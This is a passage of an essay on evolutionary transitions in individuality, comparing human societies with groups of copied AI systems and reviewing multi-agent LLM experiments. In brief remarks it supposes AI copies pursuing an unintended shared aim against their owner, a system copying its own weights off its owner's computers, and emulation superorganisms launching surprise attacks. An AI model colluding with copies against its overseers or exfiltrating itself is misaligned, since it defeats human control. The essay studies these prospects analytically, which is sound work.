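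Human societies have no equivalent of these breeders. If ten people leave to found a new society, the chance that they are all the same sex is 1 in 512, so almost any small group of young adults could found one. Carmel's data also show that human societies developed potters and clerks without first developing breeders.

### No loss of parts

Parts of a larger individual tend to become simpler, which McShea calls a complexity drain. A free-living cell needs structures for finding food, moving and reproducing. A skin cell mainly has to stick to its neighbours and protect the body, so it needs fewer. Mitochondria lost most of their genes after their ancestors moved into other cells, and some insect workers have no ovaries.

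Nobody has looked systematically for a similar loss in humans. Our brains may have shrunk in the last few thousand years, but we have lost no body part as important as an ant's ovaries. McShea adds that people are physically able to survive alone in the wild, while human cells are not. Few city-dwellers have the skills to do so, but they could learn them, whereas a skin cell cannot regrow the structures it has lost.

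Humans have not lost parts or become permanent specialists, but we would expect the same if a transition had begun recently. Farming, for example, is far younger in humans than in ants. These two absences are therefore good evidence that no transition is complete but weak evidence that none is under way. Blurred boundaries and slow reproduction are more serious problems for the partial transition claim, because they would make it hard for a transition to continue.

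McShea suggests that humans either have not gone far towards individuality and are unlikely to, or have gone far by such a different route that "major transition" may be the wrong name for it.

### Which groups could selection act on?

The philosopher of biology Arsham Nejad Kourki considers slow reproduction the most important of McShea's reasons. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki argues that a transition in individuality requires groups that reproduce autonomously, so that selection can favour some over others and adaptations can build up over generations. The theory uses this process to explain how cells became bodies. If societies do not reproduce in this way, calling their history a transition in individuality does not explain it.

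Supporters could reply that growth should count too, as it often does in plants. But an aspen that spreads also produces more seed, whereas a human society that grows does not usually produce more daughter societies. Nejad Kourki quotes a similar point from the philosopher Kim Sterelny's *Cultural Evolution, Niche Construction and Ecological Inheritance* (2024): "large trees are not thereby fitter for having more cells."

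Sterelny also doubts that selection among groups explains much about foragers. A forager community was in contact with few others, so it had few competitors. Communities also lasted a long time, yet foragers seem to have adapted fairly quickly to new conditions. And it is hard to say which groups were competing:

- Residential bands of a few dozen people lived and worked together, but people moved between them so often that they differed little in ways selection could act on.
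- Larger groups with a shared language and customs differed more, but did not act as units.

Sterelny prefers explanations based on how people learn. A young hunter learns from several adults and from practice, so no single person's technique passes intact to the next generation. People also inherit places and tools that earlier generations have improved. Lewens (2024) likewise argues in *Cultural Selection* that selection is not necessary to explain how useful practices develop, and he stresses deliberate choices.

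The objection about bands is weaker for farming villages because their membership was more stable. It also does not apply to the warring societies in New Guinea, some of which died out and lost their customs. Selection between cultural groups may therefore have become more effective after farming began. But these groups mostly replaced one another by taking land and absorbing survivors, which is closer to growth than to reproduction.

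### Pinker and Turchin on selection and history

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to calling this kind of competition "selection". In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), he accepts that natural selection could act on groups if they copied themselves by splitting, passed on their traits faithfully and competed for a share of the total number of groups. Changes in those traits would also have to be blind to their effects, as genetic mutations are.

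Pinker argues that the usual examples of successful groups do not meet these conditions. People call monotheistic religions successful because they have many followers and much wealth and power, not because they split more often and so became more numerous than other religions. Similarly, the Roman Empire conquered the Mediterranean itself, rather than producing many small Roman Empires whose own offspring then outnumbered all other states. Changes to groups are not blind either, because leaders and reformers design institutions to solve problems. Pinker concludes that "group selection" adds little to what people already call history.

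Turchin replied in Prosocial World's *Multilevel selection is a productive theoretical framework* that multilevel selection theory makes predictions that ordinary history does not. The theory relies on the Price equation, a general formula for weighing selection among groups against selection within them. The equation implies that large states should arise where very different cultures meet and war is intense. Turchin and colleagues built a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia on this idea, and it accounted for over 60 per cent of the variation in how often each area belonged to a large state.

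This is a good answer to the charge that the theory adds nothing, but it does not show that societies reproduce. The simulated states spread by conquering their neighbours, which McShea would count as growth. Turchin describes human history as "a whole cascade" of major transitions, in which villages joined to form chiefdoms, which joined to form states. But the parts of these states, unlike the organs of a body, could still live alone. In the ninth century the Carolingian Empire broke up into kingdoms, then duchies and counties, many of which governed themselves for generations.

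Pinker and Turchin also disagree about self-sacrifice. Pinker expects people to give up their lives for a large group only if others force, pay or deceive them, and thinks that volunteers in the First World War expected a quick victory. Turchin, in *The ‘Big Mistake’ and ‘Grand Deception’ Hypotheses*, answers that British men kept volunteering after the scale of the slaughter was clear. He adds that Roman senators died at a higher rate than ordinary citizens in defeats such as Cannae, whereas an elite that had tricked others into fighting should have suffered less.

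More than 450,000 British men enlisted in September 1914, but only about 70,000 did so a year later, and the government introduced conscription in 1916. Many of the first volunteers may therefore have misjudged the danger, while a substantial minority were willing to go despite knowing it. These men may have feared shame at home or wanted to join their friends, so their willingness is not clear evidence of a motive that evolved to serve the nation.

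### Traditions as the new individual

Some supporters of a human transition avoid the problem that societies seldom reproduce by looking for a different kind of individual. *Did human culture emerge in a cultural Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?* (Davison, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) proposes an individual made up of traditions. Its social protocell hypothesis compares early human communities with protocells, the simple precursors of living cells, which were bubbles of fatty molecules with genes inside. A protocell that grew too large split, and both halves received similar genes. The genes in a bubble thus succeeded or failed together, which favoured genes that worked well together.

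Chimpanzee communities do something similar with customs such as cracking nuts. Customs spread easily within a community but rarely between communities, because neighbours are hostile. When a community grows too large and splits, both halves keep much the same customs. Davison and colleagues assume that early human ancestors lived in a similar way.

On this account, the change began about 2.5 million years ago, when traditions started to depend on one another. Eating large animals required people to collect suitable stone, make tools, obtain a carcass and cut it up. Toolmaking was of little use to someone who could not get meat, whereas a chimpanzee can crack nuts whatever other traditions its community has. Communities with better combinations of traditions fed their members better, grew, and split more often. The result was an integrated system of traditions, which the researchers call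 a sociont. They treat people as its partners, not as parts of it.

Davison and colleagues tested human culture against seven criteria for biological individuals, such as having boundaries and being indivisible. They found that it came to meet all of them except having identical information in every part. They did not expect it to meet that one, because the first cells also combined different genes.

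In *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, Davison and Michod (2023) propose that bundles of traditions and the people who practise them may together form a "bio-cultural" individual. They compare each step of the proposed transition with the evolution of volvocine algae and conclude that the evidence supports a transition. However, they find no clear reproductive division of labour among traditions or people, and they cannot say where the boundaries of a large modern cultural system lie.

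Nejad Kourki responds that traditions are traits, not individuals. A way of hunting is a trait of the people who hunt that way, much as a song is a trait of a bird. The sociont's size is also a problem. People and ideas pass too freely in and out of a sociont the size of a band, while one the size of a language group is not united enough for selection to act on it as a whole.

The comparison with traits does not settle the question, because genes are not organisms either, yet the first transitions on the 1995 list joined them and other replicating molecules into larger units. It matters more whether traditions are copied as faithfully as genes and stay together when communities split. Davison and Michod believe that human imitation is accurate enough. If Sterelny is right that learners combine what they get from many sources, there may be no lasting bundles of traditions for selection to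 favour.

Evidence about group boundaries is also mixed. Davison and colleagues cite research suggesting that stone for tools stayed mainly within small communities until about 50,000 years ago, so early groups may have been more closed than those of recent foragers. Even if they were, that gives little reason to think modern states are becoming individuals. Davison and colleagues also suggest that selection among cultural groups probably became less important as societies grew larger and more fluid.

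### Does "stalled" assume a destination?

The evidence gives some support to Okasha's objection to the word "stalled". Stearns named plausible obstacles, but there is less evidence that humans were moving towards individuality before they met those obstacles. Although people came to cooperate more and probably became calmer, nothing shows that reproduction was becoming concentrated in a few members of each group, or that groups were starting to reproduce as units.

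Living algae show that an intermediate form can succeed without evolving into something more complex. McShea has proposed a scale of "minor transitions" between a single cell and a full organism. *Gonium*, an alga that lives in small colonies of identical cells, is at the first step. *Volvox* is higher on the scale, with different types of cell and an outer layer that resembles a simple organ. Their group, the volvocine algae, probably began to form colonies more than 200 million years ago, and *Gonium* still does well without specialized cells, so biologists have no reason to consider it a *Volvox* that stopped evolving partway.

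A pause in social change does not show that a transition has stopped for good. In *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, Turchin and Gavrilets (2021) report that past societies seem to have gone through periods of little change separated by rapid change. A researcher who looked at only one period of little change could easily mistake it for a permanent stop.

The choice of words can also affect politics. Nejad Kourki warns that if people think growing control over individuals is a natural result of social complexity, they may accept a loss of freedom they could have resisted. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer argued along these lines. This risk is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before describing a unified society as the expected end of human evolution, though it does not make a theory false.

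### Three descriptions of the same facts

Human societies are large, specialized and full of competition. These facts fit at least three descriptions, which differ in what they predict.

| Description | People's separate interests | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| An unfinished transition | Become less important over many generations | Increasingly succeed by producing daughter societies like themselves |
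| A stable intermediate state | Stay important, and return when a group suppresses them | Grow and break up without becoming more like individuals |
| A different kind of change | May stay important even as people depend more on one another | Become more complex mainly through learning, planning and conquest |

Researchers could test for an unfinished transition by recording which societies each new society came from, which institutions it inherited, and whether societies with certain institutions left more descendants. When most of Spain's American colonies became independent in the early 1800s, for example, they kept its language and religion but drew on the United States and France for their constitutions. If new societies usually borrow this freely, selection among lines of descent will be weak. Researchers could also make the long-term measurements of survival and reproduction that Waring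 and Wood's theory calls for.

The best test of whether human societies are in a stable intermediate state is whether they return to it after a disturbance. If people's separate interests return whenever a group suppresses them, something is keeping societies in that state. Oneida's return to marriage and the kibbutzim's return to family homes fit this prediction. But these were small groups surrounded by ordinary families, so their members knew about ordinary family life and could go back to it.

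Societies might also become more complex without selection among daughter societies. Davison and colleagues describe a possible example at Aşıklı Höyük, an early settlement in what is now Turkey. Over more than a thousand years, its people went from managing wild goats to keeping domesticated ones inside the settlement. Each solution created new problems. Penned goats, for example, were safer from predators but attracted pests. Nobody seems to have planned the result, and it did not require one society to replace another. Ordinary problem-solving explains the change without assuming that the settlement was an individual, although Davison and colleagues suggest that it partly resembled the development of a single organism.

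The second and third descriptions can both be true, because societies can become more complex while the balance between private and shared interests changes little. Together they fit the present evidence better than an unfinished transition does. Societies have grown enormously and people depend on far more strangers than they used to, but parents still favour their own children and few societies reproduce regularly. Szathmáry's view that humans have made a major transition in a broader sense, through language and culture, is compatible with this. The claim that no transition in individuality is under way would become less convincing if societies began to reproduce regularly, daughter societies inherited most of their institutions from their parent societies, and people increasingly lost the ability to raise children outside the society they were born in.

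## Arguments from the human case to groups of AI systems

Human societies are still far from acting as a single unit, but some writers expect that AI could complete their integration. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) calls the possible end point a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. It might be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a machine far more intelligent than people.

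A singleton can exist without full unification, the state in which a group's members no longer compete in ways that affect what the group does. Its inhabitants could pursue their own goals, as people do in a liberal democracy. Conversely, a thousand identical AI systems could work for one company in perfect agreement and still face rivals outside it. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes futures in which one AI controls everything from futures in which many AIs reach some lasting balance. Even in such a balance, each competitor could be a tightly united group of copies.

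Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. One reason is that people have organized themselves into ever larger units, from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. The major transitions, in which genes joined into chromosomes, cells into bodies and insects into colonies, seem to extend this trend back billions of years. If AI makes coordination much easier, the next step might join everything into a single unit.

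But no earlier transition ended with a single individual. There are vast numbers of multicellular organisms and ant colonies, and they compete with one another. Selection among groups also requires many groups. The transitions are therefore a reason to expect larger units, but a weak reason to expect only one. Recent political history is also mixed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom writes that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make central control harder.

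### Which human obstacles apply to AI systems?

An AI model is a file of numbers that training produces, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. These copies lack some of the things that make people's interests differ.

Reproduction is the largest difference between human groups and groups of AI systems. Unlike people, running copies of a model don't have offspring of their own. When a company needs more copies, it starts them from the same file, regardless of which existing copy did the best work. Different models from one company compete weakly, because the company decides which to improve and which to retire. Models from rival companies compete more strongly, because the revenue from a popular model pays for its successors.

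Exact copies of an AI model would have a relatedness of 1, as clones do. Different models from one company often share training data and methods, but their weights differ. Even rival companies' models are trained on much the same text, so they can have similar knowledge and behavior while working for owners with opposed interests.

Copies can still have conflicting goals. If a person wants to own a particular house, two copies of that person would each want it for themselves, but if the person wants the town to have a hospital, both copies would have the same aim. AI copies share an aim only if their training and instructions give them the same one. A single owner can also give different models a common aim, whereas rival owners usually disagree at least about who should get paid.

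AI systems communicate much faster than people. One copy of a system can read a long document in seconds and pass its whole record of a task to another copy. But 1,000 agents still form 499,500 pairs, and reading every message takes computing time. Rival owners also have reasons to keep secrets.

A person can leave a group and take valuable skills with them. An AI system normally runs on computers that its owner controls, so it cannot leave unless someone, or the system itself, copies its weights elsewhere. When rival owners run a joint project, each can withdraw its own models.

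Overlapping loyalties may be as much of a problem for AI systems as for people. Copies of one model can work for two competing law firms at the same time, each with confidential instructions from its firm, while following the same rules from the developer.

| Does the obstacle apply? | Copies of one model | Different models, one owner | Models of rival owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reproduction | No | Weakly | Yes |
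| Low relatedness | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Private goals | If training or instructions create them | If training or instructions create them | Yes |
| Slow communication | Mostly not | Mostly not | Partly, because of secrecy |
| Ability to leave | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes, if an owner withdraws |
| Overlapping loyalties | If they serve different customers | If they serve different customers | Yes |

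Ownership therefore matters at least as much as similarity. Different models owned by one company face few of these obstacles while they all work on the company's own projects, but competing customers can give exact copies of the same model conflicting tasks.

### Shulman on copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that groups of copied minds could become much more united than human groups. These minds are emulations, programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

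Such a group would have several advantages:

- It could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. If someone produces 10 units of work in their best hour but averages 4, this makes the same computing time 2.5 times as productive.
- It could try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest.
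- It could test one version's loyalty thoroughly, run many copies of it and replace each copy before experience changed its values.

All of this requires emulations that do not resist deletion. Shulman thinks some people already have beliefs that would lead them to accept it. Someone might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, provided a copy from the night before carries on. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other people might accept deletion for a cause even if they did not expect to survive, as some soldiers accept death.

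Even a selfish emulation might want its copies to be unselfish towards each other. Suppose that an emulation, A, is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. Later, B can give up $1 so that C gains $3. A would want B to do this, but B would refuse if it cared only about itself. A therefore has a reason to change its motives before it splits.

Competition could then spread these groups. Owners would keep making copies until an emulation's wage barely covered the cost of running it. If a superorganism got 10 per cent more work from each hour of computing than selfish emulations did, it could bid up the price of computing until their wages no longer covered their running costs. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them.

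Unity of this kind could be very dangerous. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its population in the retaliation. Self-interested people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies, so it might think the attack worthwhile.

The same abilities could help rivals make peace. Two countries that were each governed by a superorganism could enforce a treaty with teams of inspectors that included copies from both sides. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from carrying secrets home. Shulman suggests that enough agreements of this kind could create a singleton.

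Today's language models already work partly in this way, although they are not emulations. Many conversations start from the same file, and the company can end any of them without the model's consent. Shulman's abstract for a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to any software that could replace human workers and compared the resulting groups with social insects.

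Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar argument about "copy clans", groups of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. Human organizations put a lot of effort into supervising people who have their own aims, and a copy clan could avoid much of that effort. It could also give a ruler an army of guards with no ambitions of their own, which no Roman emperor had.

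However, identical guards would also have identical weaknesses. If ten commanders each had an independent 10 per cent chance of joining a plot, the chance that all ten would join is one in 10 billion. Ten copies that reasoned alike in the same situation would all join or all refuse, so the chance would stay at 10 per cent.

### Hanson on why competition would persist

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would unite copies on anything like a world scale. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he replied to Shulman that evolution and business have both produced strong loyalty mainly in small units. The parts of one brain share values more fully than the members of a species do, and people in a team share them more fully than people in a nation.

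Keeping copies alike prevents them from specializing. A copy that has learned law and a copy that has learned engineering may be impossible to merge into one mind with both skills. Suppose a general-purpose version produces 7 units an hour at each of ten jobs, while a version trained for one job produces 10 at it. A group that uses only the general-purpose version then loses 30 per cent of its possible output. If the group allows specialists, their values may drift apart along with their skills, and detecting this could take substantial resources.

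Hanson also thinks ordinary contracts could provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree on what resources each copy would receive and when its life would end. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other groups, and applying the same rules inside a group would take little extra effort. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, so groups with shared values might become somewhat larger.

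Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society organized this way. Most emulations are copies of fewer than about a thousand people, and the copies of each person form a clan. Clan members trust one another more than they trust outsiders, but clans compete with other clans, and members grow apart as they live different lives.

Specialization may be less of a problem for today's AI than for emulations, because a company can give one copy legal documents and another engineering tools without changing the model itself. But different instructions can immediately set copies against each other. Suppose a factory will sell a machine for at least $60,000, a buyer will pay up to $100,000, and both use the same model to negotiate. The copies may quickly find a price that suits both sides, but each extra $1,000 goes from the buyer to the factory, so copies that faithfully represent the two sides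 still have opposed goals.

Copies of an AI system can gradually diverge as they accumulate different memories. A copy that has worked for a hospital for a year will have records and habits that a copy at a bank lacks, and the two may respond differently to the same request.

### What counts as one AI individual?

It is hard to say how united a group of AI systems is without knowing what counts as a member. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah with about 47,000 stems and one root system. Someone counting the trees could reasonably answer one or 47,000. "One AI" could likewise mean a model, a character the model plays or a single conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers considers similar candidates in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025).

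An agent can also start new copies of itself, give each a part of its task and later combine their results, so the number of individuals may change several times during one job. The two negotiators in the example are one individual if we count by model, but two if we count by conversation, and those two stop existing when the deal is done. They behave the same way under either count, so their goals are a better guide to conflict than the number of individuals.

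In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, the linguist Shi (2026) points out that a group can evolve as a unit without thinking as one. For Shi, the parts of a single mind must jointly keep a record of events, use it for many purposes and revise it when it proves wrong. A driver may depend completely on a navigation app without forming one mind with it. Shi sets out five levels of integration between people and AI, and at the fifth they form a single mind in this sense. Some workflows with shared records may reach the fourth level, but nobody has shown that any person and AI have reached the fifth.

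The same test could apply to groups made up only of AI systems. Agents that plan from a shared memory and correct one another's entries are closer to being one mind than agents that only exchange finished work.

### Humans and AI as a joint individual

The next transition could also join humans with AI. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) considers this much more likely than humans forming insect-like colonies, because people have strong reasons to break rules that limit their own reproduction.

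Rainey's condition is that children must inherit the interactions with AI that affected their parents' survival and reproduction. For example, a law could require everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. People whose AI helped them raise more children would then leave more person-AI pairs resembling their own, so selection would act on the pair.

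An experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, reported by Rainey, shows how an outside rule can keep partners together. They put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every community within 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both types survived. Rainey expects that such partners would eventually evolve ways to stay together without the rule.

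The experiment took about ten weeks, but 35 human generations would take some 900 years. Companies replace AI models within months, so the AI that a child inherited would soon be out of date. Personal records and settings could pass to newer models, but if everyone received the same updates, families' AI systems would differ too little for selection to have much effect.

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a 2025 opinion article. Its opening, reproduced in MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes a worldwide AI system that becomes part of how societies work but does not copy itself. A longer excerpt on SciVillage (2025) compares the possible result to a complex cell, with AI coordinating information and people providing energy, bodies and reproduction.

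Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that inheritance limits this scenario. A worldwide AI could change which people have the most children, but the human-AI partnership would not itself have offspring. It would have to reproduce and pass on its features to become a full evolutionary individual.

Rainey also suggests that AI could help businesses reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system elsewhere and recruit new staff to work with it. This could overcome McShea's objection that human groups seldom produce daughter groups. Fast-food chains already open near-identical branches, but head office usually keeps control, so the branches do not become independent competitors.

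A joint individual might not be good for the people in it. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) quotes Hochberg as saying that the change would not necessarily be threatening, since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But the stability of the whole does not guarantee that its parts will do well. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential to the cell but subordinate within it.

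### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Relatives in an insect colony help one another because natural selection favoured genes for doing so. AI copies are alike because someone copied a file, so their relatedness is no reason to expect them to help each other unless selection or training has also favoured such help.

Similar AI systems do not necessarily cooperate. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Both sides used the same neural network, but each tried to beat the other because the designers had trained it to win. Designers can also make very different programs cooperate. An aircraft's navigation software and engine-control software can work together without being derived from a common program.

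Companies select among AI models mostly for usefulness to customers, performance on tests and cost. A model can do well by these standards without helping other copies of itself. Companies can add a monitoring system within days, whereas policing in insects evolved over many generations.

Biology would become a better guide to AI collectives if AI systems began to copy themselves and people could not control which versions survived. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology warns that this kind of evolution could be unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable. Shulman's argument about markets could apply sooner, because competition for computing power could favour united groups even if people designed every member.

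Developers also do not fully control the goals that training produces, so copies of a model could share an aim that nobody intended. Their similarity might then help them pursue it together against their owner's wishes.

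## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Some of these arguments can now be tested, because researchers have begun to measure how AI agents behave in groups. An agent is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions, a memory and often tools such as a message board. The groups range from two agents playing a short game to about 10,000 working on a mathematical proof.

### Agreeing on a name

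Agents often settle on a shared convention with nobody in charge. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of one model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

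All four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, converged on a single letter, and all but the oldest model did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents converged about as quickly.

The groups developed preferences that single agents lacked, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed them. When choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories picked each about equally often. But after failing to match twice, once with each letter, they chose M either 55 or 85 per cent of the time, depending on the order of the failures. M then appeared in more successful matches, which reinforced the preference until the whole group used M.

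Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival letter. To overturn the convention, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 12 models and could estimate a tipping point for seven. Two tipped at 20 per cent and five at 30 per cent or more, so none fell in the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. With two other models, no convention formed.

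Group size may matter more than the groups of 200 suggest. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites research by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents agreed on arbitrary choices only below a certain group size, which differed between models. In mixed groups, agreement can also come from some models following others. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families and found that the stronger model's convention took over.

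A shared convention is weak evidence of shared interests. Agents lose nothing by agreeing on a letter, and drivers who compete for the same jobs and houses still all keep to the same side of the road.

### Cooperation over generations

Giving up resources to help others is a harder test. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each. In every round the agents formed random pairs, and one member of each pair could give units to the other, who received double. No pair met twice, so giving could benefit a donor only through reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round and a little about earlier gifts. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

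Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. GPT-4o became less cooperative in all five runs, and cooperation rose and then collapsed in several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude also failed in two of its five runs, where the first generation gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of its units, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three successful runs. A small difference at the start may therefore decide the outcome, though five runs are too few to be sure.

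When agents could pay to punish one another, Claude groups earned more and Gemini groups earned much less, because Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters. Punishment also has mixed effects among people.

Selection may not explain Claude's improvement. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so gifts might have grown even if the survivors had been chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in its own experiment by including a condition without selection.

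Cooperation is still unreliable among newer models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games that set private gain against the common good. It assumed that users copy the set-up of the agents that earn most, and under this assumption large groups became mostly selfish in all three games. In groups of four, selection among groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

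An example shows why larger groups can do worse. Suppose a common fund doubles every contribution and divides the total equally among the group's members. Someone who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only a fiftieth of a unit in a group of 100, so being selfish is more profitable in the larger group.

### Do copies favour one another?

Copies of a model might cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting gets more points whatever the other player does. But if a player believes that the other will make the same choice with probability *x* and will otherwise defect, cooperating gets 3*x* points on average and defecting gets 2, so cooperating is better if *x* is above two-thirds.

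Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a game of this type, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and gave each model a percentage score for how similar the other player was to it. Six models always defected when the score was 0 per cent and always cooperated when it was 100 per cent. These six began to cooperate every time at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often when the score was 80 per cent, doing so 70 per cent of the time, and cooperated less at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

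The cooperating models mostly gave their own gain as the reason for their choices and seldom mentioned the other player's welfare. This is unlike the help that sterile ants give their relatives.

The models also responded more to apparent similarity than to real similarity. Gemini and Claude cooperated more even when the similarity score was random, and models that read another model's reasoning tended to rate it as very similar to their own. There is therefore little evidence that models favour actual copies of themselves over other models that appear to reason similarly.

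Belief in similarity achieves less in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues consider a group in which everyone uses the same strategy and nobody expects to gain by changing it, given a probability *b* that each other player would make the same change. They prove that each player's payoff falls short of the best that a common strategy could give by at most this share of the range of possible payoffs:

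1 − *b*^(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of players. If *b* is 95 per cent, the shortfall is at most 5 per cent for two players and at most 62 per cent for 20. In the experiments, too, the models cooperated much less when a game had more than two players.

Agents that reason alike are at a disadvantage when they need to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of one model tended to do well when both gained by making the same choice, but that knowing they were copies could hurt them when they needed to choose differently. Similarly, two drivers who reason identically may both wait or both go when they meet at a narrow bridge. To divide labour, copies therefore need something to tell them apart, such as assigned roles.

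### Copies with a common reward

The experiment in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the most like a beehive, because its agents were all copies of one model and training reinforced every agent's actions according to the whole team's result. The agents learned to work as a small organization, in which a chief executive could hire up to eight specialists. During training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 to about 60 per cent.

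This helpfulness did not turn into general loyalty to the group. The researchers took versions of the model from different points in training and tested them on games it had not been trained on. In a public-goods game, average contributions reached 81 per cent of what the agents had, fell to 31 per cent in a later version and were about half in the last. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent across all versions, much as fines sustained giving among Fehr and Gächter's students.

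In another game, eight agents could each take a safe 4 points or join a hunt that was worth more but needed six hunters. The share who joined fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. Their reasoning included more concern that too few others would join, but it did not become more selfish.

The researchers also tested self-sacrifice, using a story about eight crew members in an underwater station with too little air. Six could survive if two left, apparently to die. Enough agents left in time in every run with earlier versions of the model. In two of the 30 runs with the last version, the crew drew lots, but most of those chosen refused to leave, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard. This suggests that identical copies with a history of shared rewards can still put themselves first, at least in fiction.

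### When larger teams do better

Adding agents helps with some tasks and hurts with others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure using the same amount of computing. Teams ranged from 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70 per cent worse on planning, where each step depends on the last. Extra agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. These patterns are only tendencies, since the paper's statistical model explained just 37 per cent of the variation.

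Work that cannot be divided limits how much faster a team can get by adding members. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that when agents received their tasks in advance, efficiency gains generally followed the classic scaling laws of computing. One of these, Amdahl's law, implies that if a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, ten agents can finish it only about five times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast.

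Agents also interfere with one another's work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents usually raised total output but made each agent less efficient. Efficiency fell from 95 to 30 per cent for GPT-5-mini and from 45 to 18 per cent for o3.

Training can improve teamwork. Zarov and colleagues' model scored 39 per cent on a set of very hard mathematical proofs when it could bring in eight specialist agents, and 24 per cent when it worked alone. Two other models generally did worse in the same kind of organization, which suggests that teamwork is partly learned. But across several tests, letting one agent think for longer produced about four-fifths of the gain. The team's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in an estimated one-third of the time.

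In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, cited by Zarov and colleagues, scores on 24-hour tasks kept rising as teams grew from one agent to 100, though the gains shrank. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether smooth fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof took 88 hours. People chose which version of the problem each group attempted, moved agents between problems and passed useful ideas from group to group. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is unclear how much using many agents helped.

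### Messages and scalar stress

A group of 10,000 agents contains almost 50 million pairs. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or about one for every 19 pairs, so most pairs never exchanged a direct message.

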